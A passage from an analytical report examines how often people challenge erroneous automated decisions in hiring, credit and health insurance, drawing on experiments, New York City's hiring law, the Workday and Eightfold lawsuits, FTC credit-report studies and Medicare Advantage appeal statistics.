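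Wang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for the results by pointing to older research in which people thought a process was fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. But they can't rule out that applicants doubted an appeal would work at a company that made so many mistakes. Applicants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system performed better than its stated error rate suggested.

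The job seekers also made their choices before any rejection, so they did not know whether they would be wrongly rejected and had no mistake to point to. The nurse, once she sees an eviction in Pueblo on her report, has a much more specific reason to ask for a review. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who know only that an AI was involved than about people who can see what it got wrong. It gives some reason to doubt that, among people who know only that an AI was involved, the number of challenges will track the number of errors. Landau and colleagues' advice to treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of flaws is still sensible, but a high rate could also mean that applicants dislike the system.

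Other research on algorithmic rejection has similar findings, although much of it measures opinions about fairness. According to Wang and colleagues' review, applicants rate fully automated hiring as less fair than hiring that involves a human, even when both perform equally well. In a loan experiment, people valued explanations and the chance to contest, but adding a human supervisor did not change how fair they thought the process was. In another study, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. This suggests a company that wants more of its errors reported might do better to offer a quick, clear review than to say more about the AI.

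### Intentions and behaviour

Both experiments record what people say they would do, and saying "I would appeal" takes no effort. In the benefits story, 87 per cent of people who called the AI's process unfair said they were likely to complain or appeal. Only about a quarter of the workers in Weil and colleagues' survey complained to anyone about a real violation. The situations differ, but a gap that large suggests that many of RAND's readers would never have filed a complaint or appeal.

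Some respondents gave conflicting answers. Treyger and colleagues let people rate each possible step separately. Among readers of the AI benefits story who called the process unfair, 87 per cent said they were likely to appeal and 24 per cent said they were likely to take no action, so at least 11 per cent must have said both.

Stated intentions are still useful for comparing versions of a message. If only one in ten people who say they would appeal actually do, the 61 and 33 per cent in the benefits story become about 6 and 3 per cent. The AI version still produces nearly twice as many appeals, but the difference falls to under three percentage points. This assumes that people in both groups exaggerate equally. The real effect would be even smaller if people who became suspicious only because of the word "algorithm" lost interest faster than those with stronger grievances.

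The conjoint has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues presented every feature as having no downside, whereas real appeals take time and may fail. People may also choose a system because it offers appeals, yet never file one.

To test the effect of disclosure directly, researchers would send otherwise identical refusal letters, mention the AI in a random half of them, and count both the challenges and the errors that reviewers confirmed. Neither experiment did this. New York City's hiring law and a large lawsuit over hiring software provide evidence of real behaviour, but people were not randomly assigned to be told about the AI.

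### New York City's hiring notices

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit and to tell applicants about the software. The Washington Legal Foundation reported that the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, received very few complaints. The low number of complaints is not enough to conclude that people who learn about an AI don't contest its decisions.

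Very few applicants may have seen a notice that an employer used AI in hiring. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, or about 3 per cent. If notices reached only 3 per cent of applicants, even a very persuasive notice would have produced few complaints.

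The true share could be higher, since an employer may send the notice by email or post instead of publishing it. Others may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with the same product can therefore have different duties, depending on how they say they use it. *Null Compliance* doesn't count a missing notice as a violation, because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

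Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes New York employers that reacted to the law by avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. That may have protected some applicants from errors, but it also left fewer people to notify.

The complaints process had problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. If people had trouble getting complaints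 to the right office, the low count is even weaker evidence of how many wanted to complain.

These complaints would have been about missing audits and notices. The law relies on applicants to report a missing notice, but an applicant who receives none may not realise that the employer owed her one, and those who receive a proper notice have nothing to report under that part of the law.

An applicant who does complain also gains little. Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue, and the fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day do not get her the job. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules don't require employers to offer one. Employers also give the notice before the decision, either with the job posting or in a message to applicants, so an applicant who hears nothing for two months may not connect the silence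 with the notice.

New York's experience therefore can't settle whether telling people about an AI makes them contest its decisions, but it shows that a duty to give notice can exist for years without many people demonstrably receiving one. This reduces *a* in the chain formula, regardless of people's suspicion or courage.

### Content moderation in the EU

Social media platforms could provide a better comparison, because they make enormous numbers of decisions and have to explain them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post must send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation in the decision. The user can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the complaint to software alone. Users get reasons whether or not a human made the decision, so a difference in appeal rates between automated and human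 decisions would not simply reflect whether users got an explanation.

Automated removals could easily have a lower appeal rate than human ones because of the kinds of posts involved, even if learning about the software made every user more likely to complain. For example, a platform might let software remove obvious spam and send sarcasm or war footage to human moderators. Spammers have much less reason to appeal than a journalist whose footage was removed. A higher reversal rate for automated removals would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software made more mistakes or that telling users about the software exposed more of them.

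A platform could largely avoid this by comparing removals of similar posts from similar accounts, or by randomly varying how prominently the statement mentions automation.

### The notice to Workday applicants

The clearest sign that people respond when they hear about a hiring AI comes from a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that thousands of organisations use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that its AI features discriminate, including by age. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can join by signing up individually. The court approved a public notice to inform them.

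Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), the notice would run for 60 days as social media advertisements paid for by the plaintiffs, and would not appear on Workday's own platform. People needed to know only that they had been over 40 when they applied for jobs through Workday to respond. They would list the employers they had applied to, and an independent administrator would check whether any of those employers had used the AI features.

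The deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the court filings that more than 15,000 people had joined by November. The advertisements did not prompt all of them, since some had signed up before the official notice and others may have heard about the case in the news. But thousands of people acted over rejections that, in many cases, they probably could not have explained.

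The 15,000 people who joined are probably a small share of those who could have. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday's tools in the relevant period, and that Workday thought the collective could have "hundreds of millions" of members. The number of older applicants must be lower, because the US workforce is only about 170 million people. Even if only two million people were eligible, fewer than 1 per cent of them joined. In RAND's hiring story, by contrast, about 31 per cent of all readers of the AI version called the process unfair and said they were likely to join a class action.

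Part of that gap comes from how people were notified. Every reader in the RAND experiment saw the story, but people who never saw the advertisement could not respond to it. The Workday plan also required applicants to remember where they had applied since September 2020, and the court wanted those who qualified to know that the employers would learn their names. A person still looking for work might well decide that responding wasn't worth the risk. A letter from each employer, sent with the rejection, would have reached more people and required them to remember less.

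The 15,000 figure is also not a count of reported errors. Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break up the collective, and the court is due to hear the request on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. An applicant can pass the administrator's check because an employer on her list used the features somewhere, even if they played no part in her own application. These are a defendant's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them.

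Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same experience, rejection or silence, with 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and with nearly 500 that had not. Workday uses this to argue that its software did not cause the rejections. The similarity also illustrates how little an applicant can infer from a rejection alone, since only about a fifth of those employers used the features and applicants saw the same outcomes from the rest.

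This suggests that AI notices could help identify which decisions involved the software, whether or not they make people suspicious. Under the court's plan, the lawyers must ask Workday's customers what the software recommended about each person who joined, and the plaintiffs must eventually prove that it did not recommend them. If every employer had told each applicant at the time whether the software had scored her, far more people would have known whether they had a claim, and the court could have identified the relevant rejections without asking hundreds of employers to search their records.

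## Credit denials: giving people the reasons and the data

Many of the people who joined the Workday case could only guess why employers had turned them down. People refused credit in the United States can learn more, because federal law since the 1970s has required lenders to give reasons for a refusal and has let applicants see and dispute the credit records behind it.

These rules apply however the lender makes its decision, and the letter does not have to mention AI. Credit denials are therefore evidence about giving people reasons and data, not about disclosing AI involvement.

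### From the refusal letter to a corrected file

If a lender refuses the nurse in Denver a car loan, it must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Typical reasons are "collection account on file" (an unpaid debt sent to a debt collector) and "balances too high relative to credit limits".

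If a credit report played any part in the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the letter to name the consumer reporting agency that supplied the report, usually Equifax, Experian or TransUnion. The letter must give the credit score the lender used and the main factors that lowered it. It must also explain that the nurse can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it.

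Suppose the nurse's report lists a $1,900 furniture store debt that belongs to the other woman with her name. The nurse disputes it. The agency must pass her dispute to the business that reported the debt, known as the furnisher, and normally has 30 days to reinvestigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify, and tell her the result. If it keeps the entry, she can add a short statement to her file or sue.

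Correcting the file does not reverse the refusal. The lender has no duty to reconsider, so the nurse has to apply again. Unless she asks the agency to send the correction to the lender, the lender may never learn that it refused a good customer because of someone else's furniture debt.

The reinvestigation can also be superficial. If the agency only asks whether an entry matches the furnisher's records, it will miss the furnisher's own mistakes. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her account, but whose credit report, she claimed, still showed a growing balance and a written-off debt. She sued the issuer and three reporting agencies, alleging that the agencies had not reasonably reinvestigated her disputes. A federal court in Illinois let the case continue but has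 not decided whether the agencies were at fault.

### What people find with expert help

The best-known figures on credit report errors come from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. It recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in their demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them look for possible errors in their credit reports, 2,968 in all. The FTC encouraged participants to dispute any error that could affect their credit standing, using the ordinary legal process. The company behind the FICO credit score rescored the reports with possible errors, and the researchers compared the reports before and after the disputes.

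| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Identified an error that might affect their credit score | 26% |
| Had an error corrected after disputing it | about 20% |
| Saw a credit score change after a correction | slightly over 10% |
| Had an error that could make loans or insurance cost more | about 5% |
| Saw a score change by more than 100 points | 0.4% |

About four out of five people who filed a dispute got some change to their report. This high success rate for complaints suggests that people can be good judges of errors when they can see their own data.

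However, the study measured what people could find with help, which may be far more than they usually find. In the chain formula, the FTC set *a* close to 1 by giving people their reports, raised *s* by giving them an expert, and raised *c* by encouraging them to dispute errors. A refused applicant gets a letter and has to request the report, check it and dispute any errors alone.

The figures also measure errors in files, not wrong decisions. Participants had not necessarily applied for anything, and a small score change often makes no difference to a lender. The effect depends partly on how many reports a lender checks. For 4.1 per cent of participants, the score on at least one report changed by 30 points or more, but the average score across all three reports changed that much for only 1.6 per cent.

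A correction doesn't prove that there was an error, either. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, point out that some furnishers change disputed data automatically, whatever their records show, while others may trust their own records even when the consumer has evidence that the records are wrong. Automatic changes make errors look more common than they are, while refusals to correct real errors make them look rarer. Turner and colleagues do not know which practice is more widespread.

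In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants whose disputes were still unresolved after the first study. Of these, 37 had come to accept that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up on the dispute. No one checked who was right, so some of the 84 may have been mistaken. But all of them had already filed a dispute, so even people who contest an error once may give up before anyone confirms it. The FTC recommended that the agencies improve how they tell people the results of an investigation.

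Corrections tended to last. Among participants whose reports had changed after a dispute, the FTC found only two cases, about 1 per cent, in which deleted negative information had reappeared.

### Why an industry-funded study found fewer errors

A year before the FTC's study, the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a research institute, published a similar one funded by the credit reporting industry. In it, 2,338 people reviewed 3,876 reports. Turner and colleagues, who work at PERC, compare the two studies by report rather than by person, which makes all the percentages smaller. For someone with an error on one of three reports, the error rate is 100% by person but 33% by report.

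| Share of reports | FTC | PERC | PERC, if everyone with a possible error had disputed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible error found | 23.9% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Score rose after a dispute | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 2% | just under 1% | 1.9% |
| Borrower moved to a better credit tier | 2.2% | just under 0.6% | 1.2% |

The last column assumes that unfiled disputes would have turned out like filed ones. On that assumption, most of the gap between the studies disappears, except for moves to a better credit tier. PERC's participants had no study associate to help them, and a disproportionate share of them had high scores. The studies also used different scoring formulas and tiers, so the last row is the hardest to compare.

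The adjustment roughly doubles PERC's figures, which implies that participants disputed only about half of the possible errors, even though they had agreed to take part in a study, read their reports and told researchers that something looked wrong. By contrast, PERC's share of reports with a possible error was only about five percentage points lower than the FTC's, and Turner and colleagues attribute perhaps one of those points to the difference in credit scores. Encouragement to act on errors may therefore have mattered more than expert help in spotting them, though the studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

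PERC had an interest in a low number because its funders produce the reports, but its figures are reasonably sound. The larger disagreement is about which number to emphasise. Turner and colleagues think headlines that one report in five contains a mistake are the least meaningful, because few mistakes change a score much. But even a harmless mistake can help find defects. A wrong address does the nurse no harm, but it could mean that the agency has mixed her file with a stranger's.

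Turner and colleagues acknowledge that neither study provides much insight into what causes the errors. About 200 people in the FTC study secured corrections, but the published results do not show whether those errors had 200 separate causes or whether a few faulty procedures produced most of them. Turner and colleagues list mixed files, the nurse's problem, among the subjects that still need research.

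### How many people dispute without help

One study comes closest to showing what refused applicants do without coaching. According to Turner and colleagues, the credit reporting industry's trade association commissioned a consulting firm in 1992 to study people who had been denied credit. Only 8 per cent asked for their credit report, and 2 per cent disputed something in it. Lenders reversed their decisions for 3 per cent of those who had asked for a report.

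Out of every 10,000 refused applicants, about 800 asked for the report, 200 disputed it and 24 got the decision reversed. Turner and colleagues infer from this that reporting errors caused the denial for only 0.24 per cent of applicants. That would follow only if every applicant with a damaging error had found it, disputed it and won. Since 92 per cent never looked at their report, 0.24 per cent is better read as the share of refusals that the process reversed, and the true share of wrong refusals could be much higher.

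For a rough idea of how much higher, suppose that 5 per cent of refused applicants had a costly error, as in the FTC's sample of the general public. That would be 500 people in every 10,000, and the process would have helped about one in 20 of them. The comparison is loose because two decades separate the studies, a costly error does not always change a lender's decision, and refused applicants probably have more negative entries than most people, both true and false. People can also now get a report online in minutes, whereas in 1992 they had to wait for the post.

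In 2003 the trade association told Congress that consumers, whether or not they had been refused credit, filed about four million disputes a year, and that errors in the report accounted for between 10.5 and 54 per cent of them. That range is too wide to infer much about the error rate from the number of disputes alone.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a better way to measure how well people notice errors is to insert false entries into credit reports and count how many the reviewers catch. This would estimate *s* directly, because the researchers would know which entries they had falsified. It could also show whether people overlook errors in their favour more often than harmful ones.

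### How a lender turns a score into reasons

Applicants can check the reasons for a refusal only if the lender can work out what they are. This is easy with an old-fashioned scorecard, where the lender awards points for each factor, such as 40 for having no missed payments, and adds them up. To find the reasons, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with applicants in general.

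A machine-learning model doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each factor, because the effect of one factor may depend on another. High card balances might raise the predicted risk much more if the applicant also has an unpaid debt. One common way to measure each factor's contribution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The lender starts from a reference applicant, changes the factors one at a time until they match the real applicant, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

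Here is a made-up model with two factors. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12 per cent.

| File given to the model | Card balance, share of limit | Collection account | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 30% | no | 4% |
| Only the balance changed | 90% | no | 8% |
| Only the collection account changed | 30% | yes | 10% |
| The nurse's file | 90% | yes | 20% |

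The nurse's risk is 16 points above the reference applicant's. The high balance adds 4 points if the lender changes it first and 10 if the lender changes it second, for an average of 7. The collection account adds 6 points if changed first and 12 if changed second, for an average of 9. Together, the two averages account for all 16 points. The letter would list the collection account first and the high balance second.

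The nurse would recognise at once that the collection account is not hers. If the agency deletes it, her risk falls to 8 per cent and the lender should approve her next application. The system works well here because the lender's software identified the entry that raised her risk and the nurse could report that it was wrong.

The same model and arithmetic can produce different reasons, however, depending on the reference applicant. If the lender had compared the nurse with someone who also had a collection account, her card balance would have explained the whole gap, from 10 to 20 per cent, and the collection account none of it. The letter would then mention only the balance, which is accurate, and she would have less reason to look for the false debt.

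A credit model can have hundreds of inputs, so lenders usually group them under a limited number of standard phrases, called reason codes, and list up to four on the denial notice. Someone has to decide which inputs belong under which phrase, and a wrong or vague match can hide an incorrect entry in the applicant's data even when the calculation is right.

### Correct data and a defective model

The dispute process tests whether the data about a person are true. It does not test whether the model uses them sensibly.

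Suppose a lender trains a model on records from several card companies, and one company leaves the balance blank on accounts it has written off. The lender's software reads each blank as zero. Most of those borrowers had stopped paying, so the model learns that people with a zero balance are likely to default. A teacher who pays off her cards every month then applies for a loan. A sound model would put her risk of default at 3 per cent, but this one puts it at 14, and the lender refuses her.

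Her letter gives the reason as "insufficient balance activity on revolving accounts". That is accurate, because her zero balance did lower her score, and it sounds like something a bank might care about. She orders her credit report and sees a zero balance, which she knows is correct. If she disputed it anyway, the agency would confirm it and close the case. She might take the letter as advice and start carrying some debt to improve her chances.

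The lender may not notice the fault either, because it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The fault would be easier to see if someone compared several such letters, or ran the teacher's file through the model with a small balance instead of zero and saw the predicted risk fall, but the notice law gives her no way to do either.

For some defects, then, reasons and data can make a wrong decision look more justified.

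### Federal guidance on AI and credit refusals

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency mainly responsible for these laws, saw a risk that complex models would produce useless reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that the agency, in Circular 2022-03, told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal. Lenders therefore could not excuse a vague letter by saying that nobody understood the model.

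Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for credit denials. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI could not tick the nearest item on the checklist if it did not accurately describe what the model had considered. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the agency was concerned that some lenders' models used data not usually found in credit files, some of it with no obvious connection to repaying a loan. Lenders had to disclose such factors even if they would surprise the applicant.

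Surprising reasons are probably the most useful for finding defects. An applicant who is told they were refused because of where they shop would be more likely to challenge the decision than one who is told they have "insufficient credit history." But a free credit report would not contain the shopping data, so the applicant might be unable to check the facts behind the reason.

The circulars set out how the CFPB read the law. They are evidence that the regulator considered inaccurate reason codes a serious risk, but they did not measure how often lenders gave wrong reasons.

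In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists Circular 2022-03, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03. Both also list a 2022 circular on the reasonable investigation of credit report disputes. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

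The agency may have reversed course on AI. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 again holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning. Liput, who runs a risk management company, may have misdated the old Circular 2022-03, which closely matches in number, month and content. Either way, lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which withdrawing guidance does not change.

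The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, the new rule's three main subjects do not include refusal notices. But the rule states that the Act creates no liability for "disparate impact", meaning harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. A lender whose model wrongly marks down one group, without anyone intending it, therefore has less reason to fear a federal claim under the Act and less reason to look for the error.

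Changes to the CFPB's complaint system may matter more for finding defects. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and was overhauling its portal. The agency blamed abuse by social media influencers and by credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed. If it is right, many of the extra complaints dispute accurate entries, and the rise is weak evidence that credit reports got worse.

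In August 2026 the agency announced that it would stop publishing its data visualisations and consumers' own descriptions of their complaints. Consumer advocates warned that this would make patterns of misconduct harder for the public to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. The teacher with the zero balance could previously have searched those descriptions for other people refused for the same odd reason. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to connect separate complaints to one defect.

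### The attempt to extend credit rights to hiring scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets stricter rules for employers who buy background reports on job applicants than it does for lenders. An employer must get the applicant's permission before obtaining the report, and must give her a copy and a description of her rights before rejecting her because of it. She can therefore correct a mistake before the employer rejects her, whereas a borrower usually learns of a mistake after the refusal.

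Two job seekers want these rules to cover AI hiring scores. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc.* (2026), alleges that Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 and that employers typically look only at those with high scores.

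The complaint describes how the score works, based on Eightfold's published material. A language model compares the applicant's résumé with the job description. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit between past job titles and the new one, and the applicant's resemblance to successful employees. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features into a score in half-point steps.

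The legal theory rests on two definitions from 1970. A consumer report is any communication from a reporting agency about a person's creditworthiness, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics" or way of living that helps decide whether she gets credit, insurance or a job. A reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply reports to others. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold does this, so it owes applicants the same access and right to dispute errors as a credit bureau does. Fortune (2026) also compared Eightfold to agencies that have to explain a low credit score.

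Kistler's experience shows how little an applicant may know without such rights. In December 2025 Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal and got no interview. The application link contained "eightfold.ai/careers", but she received no copy of any report. The complaint therefore alleges only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected her social media profiles, location data and internet activity. Lawyers use this phrase for facts they expect to prove but cannot yet document. Without the report, she cannot establish whether it contains a false entry.

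Eightfold denies that the Act applies. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that employers build into their own hiring systems, and that the software analyses information applicants have provided for the employers' internal use. On this view, Eightfold is more like a company that sells spreadsheets than one that sells background checks. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* identifies another possible defence, an exemption for information that comes solely from dealings between the person and whoever makes the report.

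Much therefore depends on where the data come from. If the software uses only what Kistler typed into PayPal's form, Eightfold's argument is fairly strong. If it adds facts about her from elsewhere, Eightfold looks more like a credit bureau, and the plaintiffs say its privacy policy confirms that it takes data from LinkedIn, GitHub and other sites. The question is harder when a score uses only the applicant's own résumé but comes from a model trained on millions of other people's. The plaintiffs rely on 2024 CFPB guidance suggesting that collecting data to train such a model could be enough to treat a company like a credit bureau. A court does not have to follow that guidance, and TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should settle the question instead of courts stretching an old law.

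A win for the plaintiffs would probably expose some kinds of error much better than others. An applicant could spot a missing degree or a job that belonged to someone with the same name. She would find it much harder to dispute a prediction about her future job titles, or the label "introvert", which Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives as an example of how the platform describes people. No record exists to check such a label against. And if the model had learned to undervalue a good career path, the applicant, like the teacher, would have an accurate file and a low score.

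The court has not yet decided whether the Act covers Eightfold. Eightfold moved the case from state court to a federal court in California in March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a training company, and in April asked the court to dismiss it. On 1 October, Mills (2026) still treated the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

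## Appeals of denied health care and benefits

A patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment can appeal the refusal itself, whereas correcting a credit report doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider. Some insurers must report how many appeals they receive and grant, so health insurance has national figures on appeals, which hardly exist for credit.

The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Suppose the Denver nurse's father has a Medicare Advantage plan and breaks his hip. After the operation, his doctor wants to send him to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. The hospital must first ask the insurer to approve the stay, a step called prior authorisation. If the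 insurer refuses, the father or his doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

Insurers use AI to help review these requests, but the national figures don't identify the denials in which it played a part. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report the number of such denials. For now, the figures describe appeals of medical denials in general, and they don't show whether patients knew about any software used in the decision.

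### Few appeals, many reversals

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in full or in part in 2024 (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials (11.5 per cent). Insurers reversed about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7 per cent) at least in part.

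The 80.7 per cent figure covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so the figure does not show that insurers get four in five of all denials wrong.

The share of all denials that insurers would reverse if everyone appealed is

share reversible = p × r + (1 − p) × u

where *p* is the share of denials that people appeal, *r* is the share of those that the insurer reverses, and *u* is the share of unappealed denials that it would have reversed. For 2024, *p* is 0.115 and *r* is 0.807, so the reversals that actually happened make up 9.3 per cent of all denials. The figures reveal nothing about *u*.

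| Unappealed denials that insurers would have reversed | All denials that were reversible |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 40% | 44.7% |
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed denials | 80.7% |
| All | 97.8% |

The true share could be anywhere between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent. More appeals would narrow the range, but a random audit would narrow it much faster. If auditors found that 80 of 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials were reversible, they could estimate *u* at 20 per cent, plus or minus about four points. The share for all denials would then be about 27 per cent, plus or minus three or four points.

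*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports an audit of this kind by the US health department's inspector general. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and judged that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

According to KFF, insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials that year. With 7.5 per cent of denials appealed, the known reversals were about 6 per cent of all denials. If the auditors and the insurers had applied the same standard, only about one unappealed denial in 13 would have been wrong. Their standards probably differed, and the audit covered one week and a small sample. Still, the audit's result is much nearer the bottom of the possible range than one would expect from the reversal rate.

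### Who appeals

The reversal rate can be higher or lower than the true error rate, depending on who appeals. A doctor's office with limited time will tend to appeal for the patients with the strongest records, which raises the reversal rate. But the nurse's father may be too ill to appeal, or may go home because the hospital needs his bed, so the denials that nobody appeals may include many serious mistakes.

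In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, the share of denials that people appeal reveals little about the strength of those appeals. In 2022, people appealed 1.5 per cent of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 per cent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport and won only 26.3 per cent. People may appeal only the strongest equipment cases, but a low appeal rate did not always go with a high success rate. For hospital outpatient services, they appealed 6.6 per cent of denials and won only 22.2 per cent of those appeals.

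### When a reversal doesn't mean the insurer erred

Suppose the hospital forgot to send the therapist's notes showing that the father can't stand without help. The insurer's reviewer sees a patient who seems to be recovering well and denies the stay. The doctor appeals and attaches the notes, and the insurer approves the stay. The denial was wrong on the facts, but neither the reviewer nor any software misread the file. KFF also notes that a high reversal rate may reflect missing documents as well as bad decisions.

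A denial reversed because the hospital later sent missing notes can still reveal a defect. If hundreds of hospitals leave out the same notes, the insurer's form may not make clear that they are needed. But an engineer who assumed that every reversal was a model error would look for the fault in the wrong place. To find it, someone has to record why each appeal succeeded, and the insurers' public figures do not include the reasons.

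An insurer may also reverse a denial because defending it isn't worth the effort. In Medicare Advantage, every denial the insurer upholds goes to the independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the inspector general's suggestion that this gives insurers a reason to review denials closely on the first appeal.

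The US Supreme Court considered the problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The reversal rates before the Court ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent for the same benefit system. The highest rate counted only people who had asked for a hearing after losing an earlier review. The rate was 12.2 per cent across all denials, and 3.3 per cent after also excluding mistakes that the earlier review had already corrected.

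The Court wrote that bare statistics "rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness. It especially doubted these statistics because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, and 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases included a new medical examination. It considered the rates relevant but not decisive. People made all of these decisions, but the caution applies equally to appeals of an AI's decisions.

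### Why 67 per cent is not a fall from 81

Since 2026, federal rules have required many insurers to publish their reversal rates on their websites. For 2025, KFF found that these rates averaged 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (which covers people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure is well below the 80.7 per cent for 2024, but KFF calculated the two differently. The 2024 figure covers the appeals that insurers reported to the government. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, weighted by each insurer's number of members.

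The weighting alone could explain a gap of this size. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One receives 90,000 appeals and reverses 90 per cent of them, and the other receives 10,000 and reverses 40 per cent. Together they reverse 85,000 of 100,000 appeals, or 85 per cent. If the two rates are weighted by membership instead, the same decisions give an average of 65 per cent.

The real insurers differ about as much as the imaginary ones. Centene reversed more than 90 per cent of appealed denials in 2025, and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 per cent. In the 2024 data, their rates were 95.5 and 51 per cent respectively. Kaiser's rate may really have fallen, but excluding urgent requests could also have lowered it.

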